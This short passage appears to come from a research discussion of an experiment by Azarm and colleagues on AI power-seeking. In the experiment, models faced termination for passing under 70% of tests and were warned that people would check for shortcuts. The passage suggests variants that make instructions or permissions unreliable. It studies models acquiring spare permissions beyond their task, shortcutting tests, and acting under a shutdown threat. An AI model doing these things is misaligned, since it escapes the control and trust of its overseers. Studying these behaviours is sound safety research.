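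Azarm and colleagues varied whether a model faced termination for passing fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether the instructions warned that people would check for shortcuts. They deliberately told the models what permissions and resources they had and gave them test results as they worked. That makes it easier to attribute any power-seeking to the model itself, but it also removes much of the uncertainty that might have given a model a reason to acquire spare permissions. A version with unreliable instructions could test whether doubt increases power-seeking. Making the extra permissions unreliable too would test whether the effect disappears when the agent has reason to doubt the power it could gain.
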